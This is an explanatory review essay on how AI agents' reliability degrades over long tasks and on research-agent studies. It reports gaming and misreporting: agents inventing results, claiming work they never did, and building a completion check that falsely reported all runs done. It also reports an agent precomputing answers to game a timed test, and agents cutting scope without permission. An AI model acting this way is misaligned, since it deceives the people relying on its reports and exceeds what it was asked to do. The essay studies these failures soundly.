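The simplest reason reliability falls as tasks get longer is that errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and cannot repair mistakes, it gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points, which would be hard to see in a test of single steps, therefore lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. This may partly explain why time horizons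 have grown so quickly.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on tasks where a program could determine the right answer. In one task, the agent had to follow a chain to its end. Each link became visible only when the agent inspected the one before it, so it could not plan the route. With two steps, seven of the nine models succeeded every time. With 16 steps, the best model succeeded 33% of the time and four never succeeded. The models are small or old by late 2026 standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but the shape of the decline is informative. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight steps. If its failure rate per step had stayed constant, it would have succeeded 76% of the time with 16 steps, but it succeeded only 13% of the time.

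Reliability on this kind of task can fall faster than Ord's model predicts, whereas across METR's varied tasks it falls more slowly than predicted as tasks get longer. These findings are compatible because mixing easy and hard tasks flattens the average curve, even if an agent's risk of failure rises during each run. In Mittal's long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered after a first error. Mittal also projects a 24% success rate at 100 steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but this cannot be right under the model the study uses, because the success rate would fall to about 2% after only eight steps (0.61⁸).

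#### Learning from one's own mistakes in the wrong way

In 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues investigated why models do worse on later steps than on earlier ones, using a task that required almost no thought. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to every word. At each turn, the model received some words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model had the complete plan and all the knowledge it needed, so it could fail only in execution. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than small ones, even when the small models were nearly perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per turn fell as the run went on.

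The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make a new one. This makes sense for a system trained to continue text, because another wrong sum is a plausible continuation of a page of wrong sums. Making the model larger did not remove the effect. Letting it reason before each answer reduced the effect, which gives some hope for current agents, since nearly all of them reason this way. But an experiment on sums can't show that the effect has disappeared in research, where an agent may have trouble telling which of its earlier results were wrong.

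An early error can also do lasting damage even when the agent's later work is no worse. SlopCodeBench, a programming benchmark, shows this in a setting closer to ordinary work. An agent writes a program and then has to extend its own code several times as new requirements arrive. The benchmark has 20 problems with a total of 93 checkpoints. In evaluations from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 passed the core tests at 54% of checkpoints, but passed all of a checkpoint's tests at only 22%. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the figures were 52% and 24%.

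In one problem, the agent had to build a small server that runs commands. At the third checkpoint, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a rule that rejected a valid kind of input. It passed 93 of 103 tests, seven fewer than GPT-5.3 Codex, and two checkpoints later it was still seven tests behind, because everything it had added relied on the same rule. A researcher who builds a month of analysis on a slightly wrong data file faces much the same problem, because rerunning the last step does not correct the file. Agents also made their programs harder to extend. In another problem, Claude Opus 4.6 ended up with a 1,122-line function and four copies of the same sorting procedure.

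#### Lost constraints and a full context window

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes between the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and whether the system keeps information for later. The suspicion that agents fail on long tasks simply because they run out of context and forget conflates the three. With compaction, for instance, an agent can get through a very long task on a short context window.

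Mittal tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of context length. In the first version of the tasks, which presented one operation per turn and kept the full history, the odds of success fell by about 36% with each doubling of the number of steps. A second version had the same steps but a shortened history, and the odds fell by about half per doubling, so long contexts were not the main problem. A third version put all the operations into a single prompt. The odds started lower but fell about as fast as in the first version, so the back-and-forth over many turns was not the main cause either.

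The result for shortened histories fits the earlier warning that compaction can drop the reason for a decision that still matters. But Mittal's method carried forward only a limited state and the most recent part of the history, so a well-written summary might lose much less.

Vending-Bench, a simulation that the company Andon Labs published in 2025, tests agents over much longer runs. An agent operates a vending machine, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each task is simple, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in strange loops from which they seldom recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that its business had failed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

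The timing of these breakdowns did not correlate with when the context window filled up. This is good evidence that a full window was not the only cause, and it suggests that larger windows alone would not have prevented the failures. It does not rule out memory problems altogether, because an agent can overlook an order that is still in its context or fail to look up one it has saved.

In its successor, Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500, runs the business for a simulated year, and is scored on its final bank balance. Claude Opus 4.5 finished with about $5,000 on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, a few months later, with about $8,000. Agents have clearly improved, but an average balance does not show how many runs still break down. Users have also written enthusiastic reports about newer models. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, wrote that the model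 stays coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. This is the impression of people supervising their own projects, and they gave no count of failed runs.

#### Goal drift

An agent can also stop working toward its goal without forgetting any facts. It may start on a side problem that looks urgent, pursue it sensibly, and never return to the original question. For the chemist, building a better cell would have been such a problem. The FBI episode is more extreme, since by then the agent was no longer trying to sell anything.

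Drift is harder to measure than wrong sums because changing direction is sometimes right. The chemist, for example, abandoned her water hypothesis and started looking at pressure. To tell such a change apart from drift, a supervisor has to know whether it serves the original goal, and a program that checks individual steps would probably miss the difference.

These mechanisms call for different remedies. Checks between stages limit compounding errors. A fresh session with a corrected record may help a model that is imitating its own mistakes, and rereading a short list of constraints before each stage may keep an agent from losing track of them. A person or another model could check for drift by regularly comparing the current work with the original question. One could find out which problem dominates by stopping an agent halfway through a project and giving three fresh copies the full history,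 a corrected history and a summary, respectively. If the copy with the corrected history did best, the mistakes left in the full history were doing harm.

### From two working days to a month

A working month is about 167 hours, or about 3.4 doublings from the 50% horizon of 16 hours that METR measured in the spring of 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 to 4 months, that would take 12 to 14 months, and the best models would complete half of all month-long tasks by about the middle of 2027. If METR's old and new suites are comparable, the reported work-week horizon would already account for 1.3 of those 3.4 doublings.

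The evidence for the pace is fairly solid. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The only bias the reanalysis could not test was that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. Extending the trend is riskier, because multiplying the human time by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and nobody yet knows how going from 16 hours to 167 compares.

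A 50% success rate on month-long tasks would also be a modest standard for work that others build on. Under a constant failure rate, an 80% chance of completing a month-long task requires a 50% horizon of about 520 hours, or another 1.6 doublings. The extrapolation also assumes that month-long research resembles METR's long software tasks, which have clear goals and checkable results. METR's newest results on tasks without these features are much less encouraging. According to Newsroom America, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that depends far more on good judgment than on a month of coherent work.

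## What happens when AI agents run a research project for days?

METR can measure time horizons because a program scores every task. Nobody can write such a program for an open research question, so an expert has to judge the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that its authors had finished but not yet made public. The agent worked for six days and wrote its own paper, which those authors then reviewed. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent could not have seen the answer in its training data or looked it up online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

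### Six days and $3,000

The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In the first, here called the persona project, the question was whether a language model's personality consists of separate traits that a developer could measure and control by changing the model's weights. In the second, the alarm project, the question was how to warn users when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data, without also warning them about harmless changes in the data. The people who wrote the papers wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches.

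The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in the OpenClaw scaffold. For each project it had $3,000 for calls to the model, additional credit for renting GPUs, its own computer and full access to the web. It could start subagents, keep a research log, and check its remaining time and money at any point. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. The agent could also submit drafts to three outside AI review services. People stepped in three times: to repair a bug in the scaffold, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for more readable versions of the papers.

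The original authors gave the persona paper 2 points out of 6, a rejection, and the alarm paper 1 point, a strong rejection. They objected to poorly chosen data, experiments without a clear rationale, and dense writing. But the engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Before the runs, nine of the eleven coauthors who answered a survey question expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, which proved too pessimistic. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the original authors' own.

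### One project from start to finish

In the persona project, the agent set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods. The first method soon gave some basic positive results, so the agent ignored the other two and ended its exploration after about five hours. Kirgis and colleagues had already seen agents commit too early in pilot runs, and had tried to prevent it with a rule that writing could not begin for 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient.

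The agent hoped to show that changing a model's trait would also change behaviour it had not trained the model on, but dropped the claim when an early test found no such effect. According to Kirgis and colleagues, both agents rejected reasonable hypotheses using underpowered tests, which are too small or weak to detect a real effect reliably. A negative result from such a test is only weak evidence against an effect. Suppose the agent had considered the effect as likely as not, and its test had a 30% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. A negative result should have lowered its estimate only from 50% to 42%.

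The agent used GPU time to confirm the negative finding on several sizes of Qwen and on Llama 3, when it could have built a stronger test. David Africa, one of the original authors, later thought the effect was missing largely because the training sets were small and hand-written. Repeating the experiment on larger models does not fix weak training data.

The referee subagent gave the first draft 3 out of 10. The agent ran the stronger follow-up experiments the referee asked for. One of these, a comparison with a rival method on the same training budget, overturned the paper's main claim. The agent then reported that the paper was finished, although the referee still rated it below the acceptance threshold. When the researchers gave it another day, the agent spent nine hours testing a new method on three GPUs. The method failed, and the agent recorded the result and stopped. By then it had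 used just over a third of its budget for model calls.

The agent kept track of its project throughout, and most of its steps followed sensibly from the previous result. But Africa noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The battery chemist also gave up her first hypothesis, but her failed batches led her to a better question.

The alarm project went similarly. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that information from inside the model offered no advantage for this purpose. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap".

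### Good criticism, weak responses

The agents' referee subagents had warned them about many of these problems and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. In the persona project, the referee complained, as Africa did, that the agent had hand-picked convenient traits. In the alarm project, the referee pointed out that failing to find an advantage with six hand-designed statistics does not show that none exists, which was also Nguyen's main objection.

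The agents responded to the reviews mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and did not rethink the data or methods. This may be partly because the reviews listed serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside service, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues see a gap between AI's ability to judge research and its ability to produce it. If AI is more reliable at judging, developers might use its verdicts in training. But the evidence for this is weak, because both papers were bad, and a referee that rejects everything would have done just as well. The AI referees were also too generous, mostly returning a "weak reject" for papers that the experts firmly rejected. Giving the same referees the original authors' papers, mixed with other accepted and rejected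 submissions, would show whether they can tell good research from bad. Their detailed criticisms are better evidence than their verdicts, because a referee that rejected papers indiscriminately would be unlikely to identify the experts' main objections so often.

### Lost coherence, absent learning or poor judgment?

Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures: poor judgment about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to flaws in the design, too little backtracking from dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following its instructions.

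Instruction drift is the clearest loss of coherence. The agents acknowledged the rules about exploration time early on and later ignored them. Both papers ran one page over the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review. Each agent had one paid credit for the best outside review service, but only one agent used it. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of such instructions during compaction.

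Forgetting explains much less about the other failures. The agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, although their logs show that they checked it often. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its referee. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have learned from human writing how much work fits into an hour, and don't recognise that they can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. If so, the agents had the relevant facts but misjudged what they could do with them. Learning on the job might correct this, since people who finish one project far too early usually plan the next one differently.

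The failure to backtrack is harder to diagnose. The agents could have started subagents with no record of the failed approach, but they rarely used them to start over. Some of the study's coauthors blame a lack of creativity, and others blame epistemic lock-in, a failure to let go of an early conclusion. An agent with epistemic lock-in would be too consistent with its earlier work, so a better memory alone would not help it. The setup may have made matters worse, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had none worth writing, which made a negative result a natural way to finish.

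Poor judgment about the data was the most damaging failure, because it came early and everything else depended on it. An agent chose a weak dataset in its fifth hour, before it had much time to forget anything, so the failure did not require a long project. Experience might have taught the agent to choose better, since experienced researchers know how easily a small test misses a real effect, but training before release might have done the same.

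#### A second model and scaffold

OpenClaw's bug could have caused some of these problems, but it is probably not the main cause. It forced 14 resets in the alarm project and five in the persona project, and the agent lost accumulated context each time, yet the two runs failed in similar ways.

As a further check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex. A loop restarted the agent with a fresh review whenever it stopped with time and money left. This agent spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and began scaling up a candidate only when little was left, so it too ran underpowered experiments. It also made no new contribution, although it found a real dataset with changes over time or between places, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial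 changes.

Restarting the agents kept them from stopping early but didn't make them use their resources well, which suggests that they need more than a push to continue. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve OpenClaw using logs from the pilot runs. Like the agents that did the research, it had trouble with small samples, and it made sweeping changes based on a single example.

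The study covered very few cases, with only two questions and five runs, including the pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could have influenced how they designed the study and read the logs. They released the reviews and most of the materials so that others can check. Bias probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, because objections such as unsupported conclusions and missing comparisons do not depend on who wrote the paper. Generalizing from these two papers to all AI research is more doubtful, because much of that research may need less originality than a good conference paper.

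### When a program keeps score

Agents do better when they get a score for every attempt. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks in AutoResearchEval. Each task gives the agent a working but deliberately poor program and 2 to 12 hours to improve it. A verifier scores the result from 0 to 1, based on the starting program and an expert's solution. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.74. All seven models were good at turning ideas into working code, but they differed more in how quickly they found a strong approach.

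The study also measured directly whether agents learn during a run. About halfway through, Li and colleagues made two copies of the agent's current program. The agent continued as usual with one copy and started afresh with the other, without its earlier context, notes or code comments. For six of the seven models, the next version was better on average with experience than without it, by 0.04 to 0.15 points. The exception was Kimi K2.7 Code, which did about 0.01 points worse with experience. So most agents benefit from their own experience within a run, at least when they can check their attempts with a verifier. Occasionally the experience did harm, because the agent carried forward a premature conclusion or kept refining a mediocre solution.

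Carrying lessons from one task to another worked less consistently. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from one task and used it on others of the same type. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 0.09 points on average, partly because its lessons included reminders to check constraints and undo bad changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.02 points. Claude Opus 4.7 spent six rounds on one task trying to store and reuse earlier results, a trick it had learned on another task, even though nearly all the inputs were new. In one task, Gemini learned to compute the answer during the warm-up and return it during the timed test, which raised its best score by 0.62 without making the computation any faster. In a research project with no verifier, an agent would find it even harder to tell a useful lesson from a misleading one.

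Li and colleagues describe current agents as "engineering optimizers". Only three of the 252 best solutions contained an idea that clearly went beyond established approaches. People checked only the solutions that an AI model had marked as novel, so the count may miss some. The tasks rewarded better programs, so an agent had no reason to try something original if a known technique would score as well.

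A modest change to the scaffold could help agents abandon a failing approach. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 revise the scaffold over four rounds. One of its additions had the agent check, after every five saved versions, whether progress had stalled and a larger change was worth trying. On one task the agent then switched from Python to C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The revised scaffold as a whole also helped on similar tasks and with another model, but didn't clearly help on other types of task. The scaffold could also use a score to detect stalled progress, but the agents in the shadow evaluations had no such score.

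*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the name AutoResearchEval, but for a different set of 100 tasks, most of them open-ended. It analyses 800 runs, sorts the failures into 45 patterns, and traces these to one weakness: agents do not reliably check their claims against their results, revise what doesn't hold up, and question whether their approach was sound. This fits the shadow evaluations well. The paper attributes the weakness to the models rather than the scaffolds because it appeared in all eight model-scaffold combinations. But each model ran in only one scaffold, and six of the eight ran in Claude Code, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Li and colleagues tested three models in several scaffolds. The best scores changed by at most 0.035 points, but the average scores of two models improved, so the choice of scaffold mainly affected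 consistency.

### Newer models on open questions

Claude Opus 4.8 is no longer a leading model. The researchers behind the shadow evaluations said in an essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they planned to test newer models and more papers. Until they do, the closest evidence on newer models comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), whose nine agents included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

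Ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, contributed 15 unpublished ideas for following up on earlier papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. For each idea, they listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. The agents received these conditions along with the original paper, its code and its data. They had no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times unless the agents judged their work complete. The 135 attempts took about 14 hours on average.

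No paper met all the conditions. In 114 papers, the judge found at least one problem that made the work untrustworthy, such as a description that didn't match the code, a number that didn't match the logs, or a claim about work the agent had never done. All 15 papers by Claude Opus 4.8 failed this integrity check, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the same model had misrepresented its results. The findings may differ partly because Lee and colleagues failed a paper for a single violation, and also because Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its subagents. The main agent caught five results that the subagents had invented or misreported.

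Newer models did much better on this check. GPT-6 Astra passed it with 11 of its 15 papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 with four.

| Model | Integrity items passed | Items on the scientists' other conditions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% |

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have favoured its own papers. Requiring papers to meet every condition makes the agents look worse than they are, since 128 papers had inadequate files or records, and some of the missing items were documentation. If passing 90% of the items about scientific success were enough, GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded on four papers. Still, the judge found that 83 papers missed the scientific targets themselves, which better record-keeping would not fix. All the papers came from agents, so the results do not show how well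 a human scientist would do on the same list.

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent was too easily satisfied with its own checks. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement but documented it or carried on instead of fixing it, and in 21 it reduced the scope of the work without permission.

Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but its program for launching the experiments included them at only one. It then built its completion check from the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported that all 41 runs were complete when four planned runs had never started. Comparing the runs with the original plan would have caught this loss of coherence. GPT-5.6 Sol remembered its goal but stopped pursuing it. It acknowledged that its method missed the target for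 learning from little data and did worse than the baseline on three new materials, and then it wrote the paper anyway.

Lee and colleagues also found no link between running time and the share of conditions met among papers by the same agent. That doesn't prove that extra time is useless, because agents may spend longer on harder problems. But older tests point in the same direction. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts on AI research tasks when time was short, but worse when it was long.

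### Papers that passed peer review

A few papers written by AI have nevertheless passed peer review. Sakana AI's system, AI Scientist-v2, produced three manuscripts for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. According to Kirgis and colleagues, one scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana AI withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at the main conference of a language research association, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

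An acceptance shows that a system can produce such a paper at least once, but it is little evidence of how often, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

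*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts to take a research idea to a finished paper using a system of six AI modules, with Claude Code running the experiments. Three attempts failed. In one, the agent was supposed to combine a learned simulation of an environment with a search over possible actions. It ran into time limits after 1% of the training steps and switched to a simpler, more familiar method. One agent announced that its hypothesis had succeeded, although the reward signal was a placeholder and the method it had matched was performing at less than a tenth of its published level.

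The fourth attempt tested a method for detecting prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, but the method didn't work well. Agents4Science 2025, a new conference that required an AI as first author, accepted the paper along with 47 of 253 others. The two researchers helped choose the idea and used Claude Code to tone down overconfident claims in the text. People also stopped most of the failing experiments, so the system did not show that it could recognise a dead end.

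Forgetting played a larger part in these runs than in the shadow evaluations. The coding agent repeatedly made up experimental settings instead of looking them up in the plan. When it wrote the paper, it neglected the earliest files, and the draft read like a list of experiments without a motivation. Trehan and Chopra used older models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Better models and scaffolds may since have reduced this kind of failure and exposed weaknesses in judgment, but the projects differ too much to be sure.

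More recent work shows a similar imbalance between execution and originality. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI reviewers rated the papers highly for correctness but gave them low marks for novelty, generality and clarity. They judged most of the papers good enough for a workshop, but none clearly good enough for a main conference. The shadow evaluations suggest that AI reviewers can overrate or underrate work, so these ratings are weaker evidence than a review by someone who has worked on the question.

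A researcher could avoid some of these failures by making the main decisions and delegating one step at a time. The agent would then have to respect decisions it did not make and work with unfinished files and abandoned attempts. *ARE-bench* (2026) tests this with 75 tasks from researchers' ongoing projects, giving the agent the full, untidied workspace. The best of seven leading models met every requirement on 66.2% of the tasks. Designing and running experiments were among the hardest stages for all seven, even though people had already chosen the project.

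## Can notes and long contexts replace learning on the job?

An agent that starts each project without a record of the last one can repeat every mistake it made there. The simplest remedy is to have the agent write notes on what it learned for later sessions to read, without changing the model's weights. Patel doubts that notes could ever make a newcomer as good as someone with practice. Researchers have begun to test this by running the same agents on the same tasks with and without access to their past experience.

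### One cycle of written memory

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could replace weight updates for most practical purposes. An agent in the battery chemist's place would go through four steps.

The agent first records its readings, commands and reasoning, including the line about the worn screw, in its context window, where they stay while it works on the fading cells.

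At the end of the project, the model writes a summary. The essay distinguishes short memories from documentation. The memories are in the context window of every later session from the start, while documentation can be long and stays on disk. One memory might be "check coatings for cracks after clamping; holder faults are in the equipment file". The equipment file would list each fault and the cells it affected.

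When the next project begins, the agent can open its saved notes. If they are too long to read, it needs a way to search them. One reader of the essay pointed to recursive language models, which keep a long text outside the context window and write code to search it or pass pieces of it to copies of themselves. This reportedly improved GPT-5's results on long texts at about the same typical cost, but took several times as long.

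Finally, to apply the note, the agent must judge whether it fits the new case. A note to look for cracks, for example, will not help with a coating that fails from heat. Some models are bad at this. The essay's author finds that Kimi K2.5 brings up notes that are irrelevant to the task.

Writing good notes is also hard, because the model has to distinguish what it learned in this session from what was already in its weights, and predict how a fresh copy will react to the note. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests training models to do this. A model would write notes after a task, and fresh copies would use them on further tasks. The score would depend on how well the model and the copies did, with a penalty for longer notes. About 10% of the further tasks would be unrelated to the original one, so that models also learn when to ignore a note. The author has not tested the idea.

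Space for notes is a smaller problem than it may seem. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens and the current task needs half of them. An agent that finishes ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each would fill the other half in 50 days. If it wrote 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last 500 days. By then a newer model could take over the notes and compress them.

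The essay concedes that notes give a model information, but that the model becomes more intelligent only when its developer releases a new generation. An agent could therefore get better at research over the years without any of that improvement coming from its own work.

### Keeping the whole record

Any summary loses something, so another option is to keep everything. Epoch AI calculates how much context this would take if an agent recorded its computer work as two screenshots a second, at 250 tokens each. A million tokens would cover about half an hour, and ten million nearly six hours. Ten billion would cover about eight months of round-the-clock work, or more than two and a half years of 40-hour weeks.

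Text takes far less space. Epoch AI estimates that what a person reads and thinks at work comes to roughly 100,000 tokens a day. At that rate, the chemist's 120 days would come to about 12 million tokens, which would fill twelve context windows of a million tokens each. The estimate leaves out what she saw through the microscope and felt when she tightened a holder.

Epoch AI partly accepts the objection that text cannot convey what people learn through practice, but suggests that a model could use idle time to connect new experience with what it already has. The model could also store the result as the internal data it computes while reading, which can hold more detail than a written summary. It is still unclear whether either method would give an agent the chemist's ability to spot mechanical damage.

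Very long contexts also need a lot of hardware. Google DeepMind decided against releasing a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of 10 million tokens because it was too expensive. Long contexts slow down AI research too, because if a model has to work for weeks before anyone can tell whether a new training method helped, its developers can try only a few methods a year. Epoch AI quotes the researcher Noam Brown, who considers this the strongest argument for expecting slow progress.

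Epoch AI expected context windows to grow rapidly, because their length had been increasing 30-fold per year. But its example of a large window was a million tokens, and *Prosaic Continual Learning*, written later, still took a million as the current size. For now, an agent on a long project has to leave most of its record outside the window.

### A memory with three layers

An agent can also keep different material for different lengths of time. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes ML-Master 2.0, an agent that competes in machine learning contests. Its memory has three layers, which hold raw code and program output from the current round of work, summaries of finished rounds, and general lessons from earlier contests.

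When a new contest begins, the system compares its description with those of past contests and fetches the lessons from the most similar ones. The agent writes a first working program, plans several directions with concrete suggestions for each, and tries them in parallel. After each round, a language model summarizes the results and the system removes the raw record from the context. In a contest on apple leaf diseases, for instance, the model noted in one summary that a larger image model and a higher resolution had been decisive. After the last round, the language model turns the whole history into a lesson for future contests.

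Zhu and colleagues tested the agent on MLE-Bench, OpenAI's collection of 75 past contests from the website Kaggle, giving it 24 hours for each. It reached medal level in 56.4% of the contests, compared with 29.3% for its predecessor. The predecessor used an older language model, though, so better memory may explain only part of the gain.

Removing one layer at a time is a fairer test. On a smaller set of 22 contests, the full system won medals in 16 (72.7%), a version without the summaries in 13 (59.1%), and a version without the general lessons in 12 (54.5%). Each version ran only once, so luck could account for much of the difference.

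In one contest, the summaries kept the context below about 70,000 tokens, when the full history would have exceeded 200,000. The general lessons are weaker evidence about learning on the job, because Zhu and colleagues drew them in advance from 407 other Kaggle contests. They did not measure whether the agent improved from one contest to the next.

### Five agents with and without their past

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five agents nine series of three to five related machine learning tasks, with 30 minutes per task. In some series the agents had to forecast electricity use or traffic, and in one they had to find the formula behind noisy measurements. Within a series, an agent could not simply resubmit its previous solution.

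Each agent did every series in two ways, either keeping its session, files and code from task to task or starting each task with a new session and an empty workspace. The researchers disguised well-known datasets and scored all submissions on hidden test data only after the run. They excluded the first task of each series from the comparison because the agents had no earlier work to carry over, which left 32 tasks per agent.

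They converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 100 and compared the first valid solution, the final solution, and a measure of speed called time convergence. Time convergence is the average, over the whole time budget, of the best score so far:

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ (best score up to time t) dt

B is the budget, and the score counts as zero until the agent submits a valid solution. Suppose one agent reaches 70 points after 6 minutes and 80 after 18. Its average over a 30-minute budget is 60. Another agent submits nothing valid until minute 15, then scores 80, so its average is 40. Both agents finish with 80 points, but the faster one's time convergence is 20 points higher.

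The real results were much like this example. Agents that had kept their state led by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the budget, 15.7 points halfway through, and 1.2 points at the deadline, when only Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were still ahead.

| Agent | Minutes to first valid solution (kept state / fresh start) | Time-convergence gain | Same gain, counted from first valid solution | Gain in final score |
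|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.5 / 18.7 | +21.3 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 / 16.3 | +20.9 | +6.6 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.7 / 11.1 | +7.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 / 8.5 | +6.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4 / 9.2 | +3.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Most of the advantage from experience came from getting started sooner. When Qin and colleagues began the clock at each run's first valid solution, only Sonnet 4.6 kept a clear lead. When they also subtracted the quality of that first solution, no agent had any lead left, so experience had not made the agents better at improving a solution they already had.

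Sonnet 4.6 is an apparent exception, with final scores that rose by an average of 7.6 points, but nearly all of that gain came from two of the nine series, the formulas (41.2 points) and the energy forecasts (18.5 points). It gained about 1.2 points on average in the other seven. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the best final scores when starting fresh, so they may have had less room to improve.

A lead that disappears after 30 minutes could still be valuable in research with time for only a few experiments. With GPT-5.6 Sol on one series, the gain in final score shrank as the budget per task grew from 15 to 60 minutes, which suggests that experience helps most when time is short. But experience saved the agents only minutes of programming. The chemist would save little time by setting up her cells faster if they still took 25 days to fade. She needs experience that helps her choose a better experiment,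 and this study offers little evidence that the agents gained that kind.

#### What happened when only the notes carried over

A kept session contains code, files and conversation as well as lessons. To test the lessons alone, Qin and colleagues gave four of the agents a fresh session for every task in the energy series and let them keep only "insight cards". An agent writes these cards about its experiments, giving a claim, the evidence for it, its scope, a recommended action and when it might fail. Some runs received the cards from earlier tasks in the series, some received cards from an unrelated series, and some received none.

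Sonnet 4.6 finished 14.7 points higher with relevant cards than with none, and GPT-5.4 finished 5.0 points higher. With unrelated cards, the gains were 14.9 and 4.8 points, so relevance made almost no difference to the final score. Perhaps any set of cards reminds an agent of sound general practice, or perhaps the runs without cards went unusually badly.

Relevant cards did not reliably save time either. Compared with unrelated cards, they improved time convergence by 25.6 points for Sonnet 4.6 but reduced it by 15.5 for Opus 5 and 27.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the whole session had helped all five agents early on, so the code and files may have mattered more than the lessons. The study did not test them separately.

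This part of the study covers four tasks, and nearly every comparison rests on a single pair of runs. Qin and colleagues repeated the main comparison three times, but only for GPT-5.6 Sol. That model's time-convergence gain varied by up to 7.1 points between repetitions, more than its average gain of 6.1 and more than twice GPT-5.4's gain of 3.0. The large gains for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are therefore much more trustworthy than the small ones. Series of five half-hour tasks also can't show what happens to an agent's notes after a year. In a small extra test, GPT-5.4 did a forecasting task after two, four or six earlier tasks. After six, its time convergence was 31 points worse than with a fresh start, but this too was a single run.

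### Notes compared with the full history

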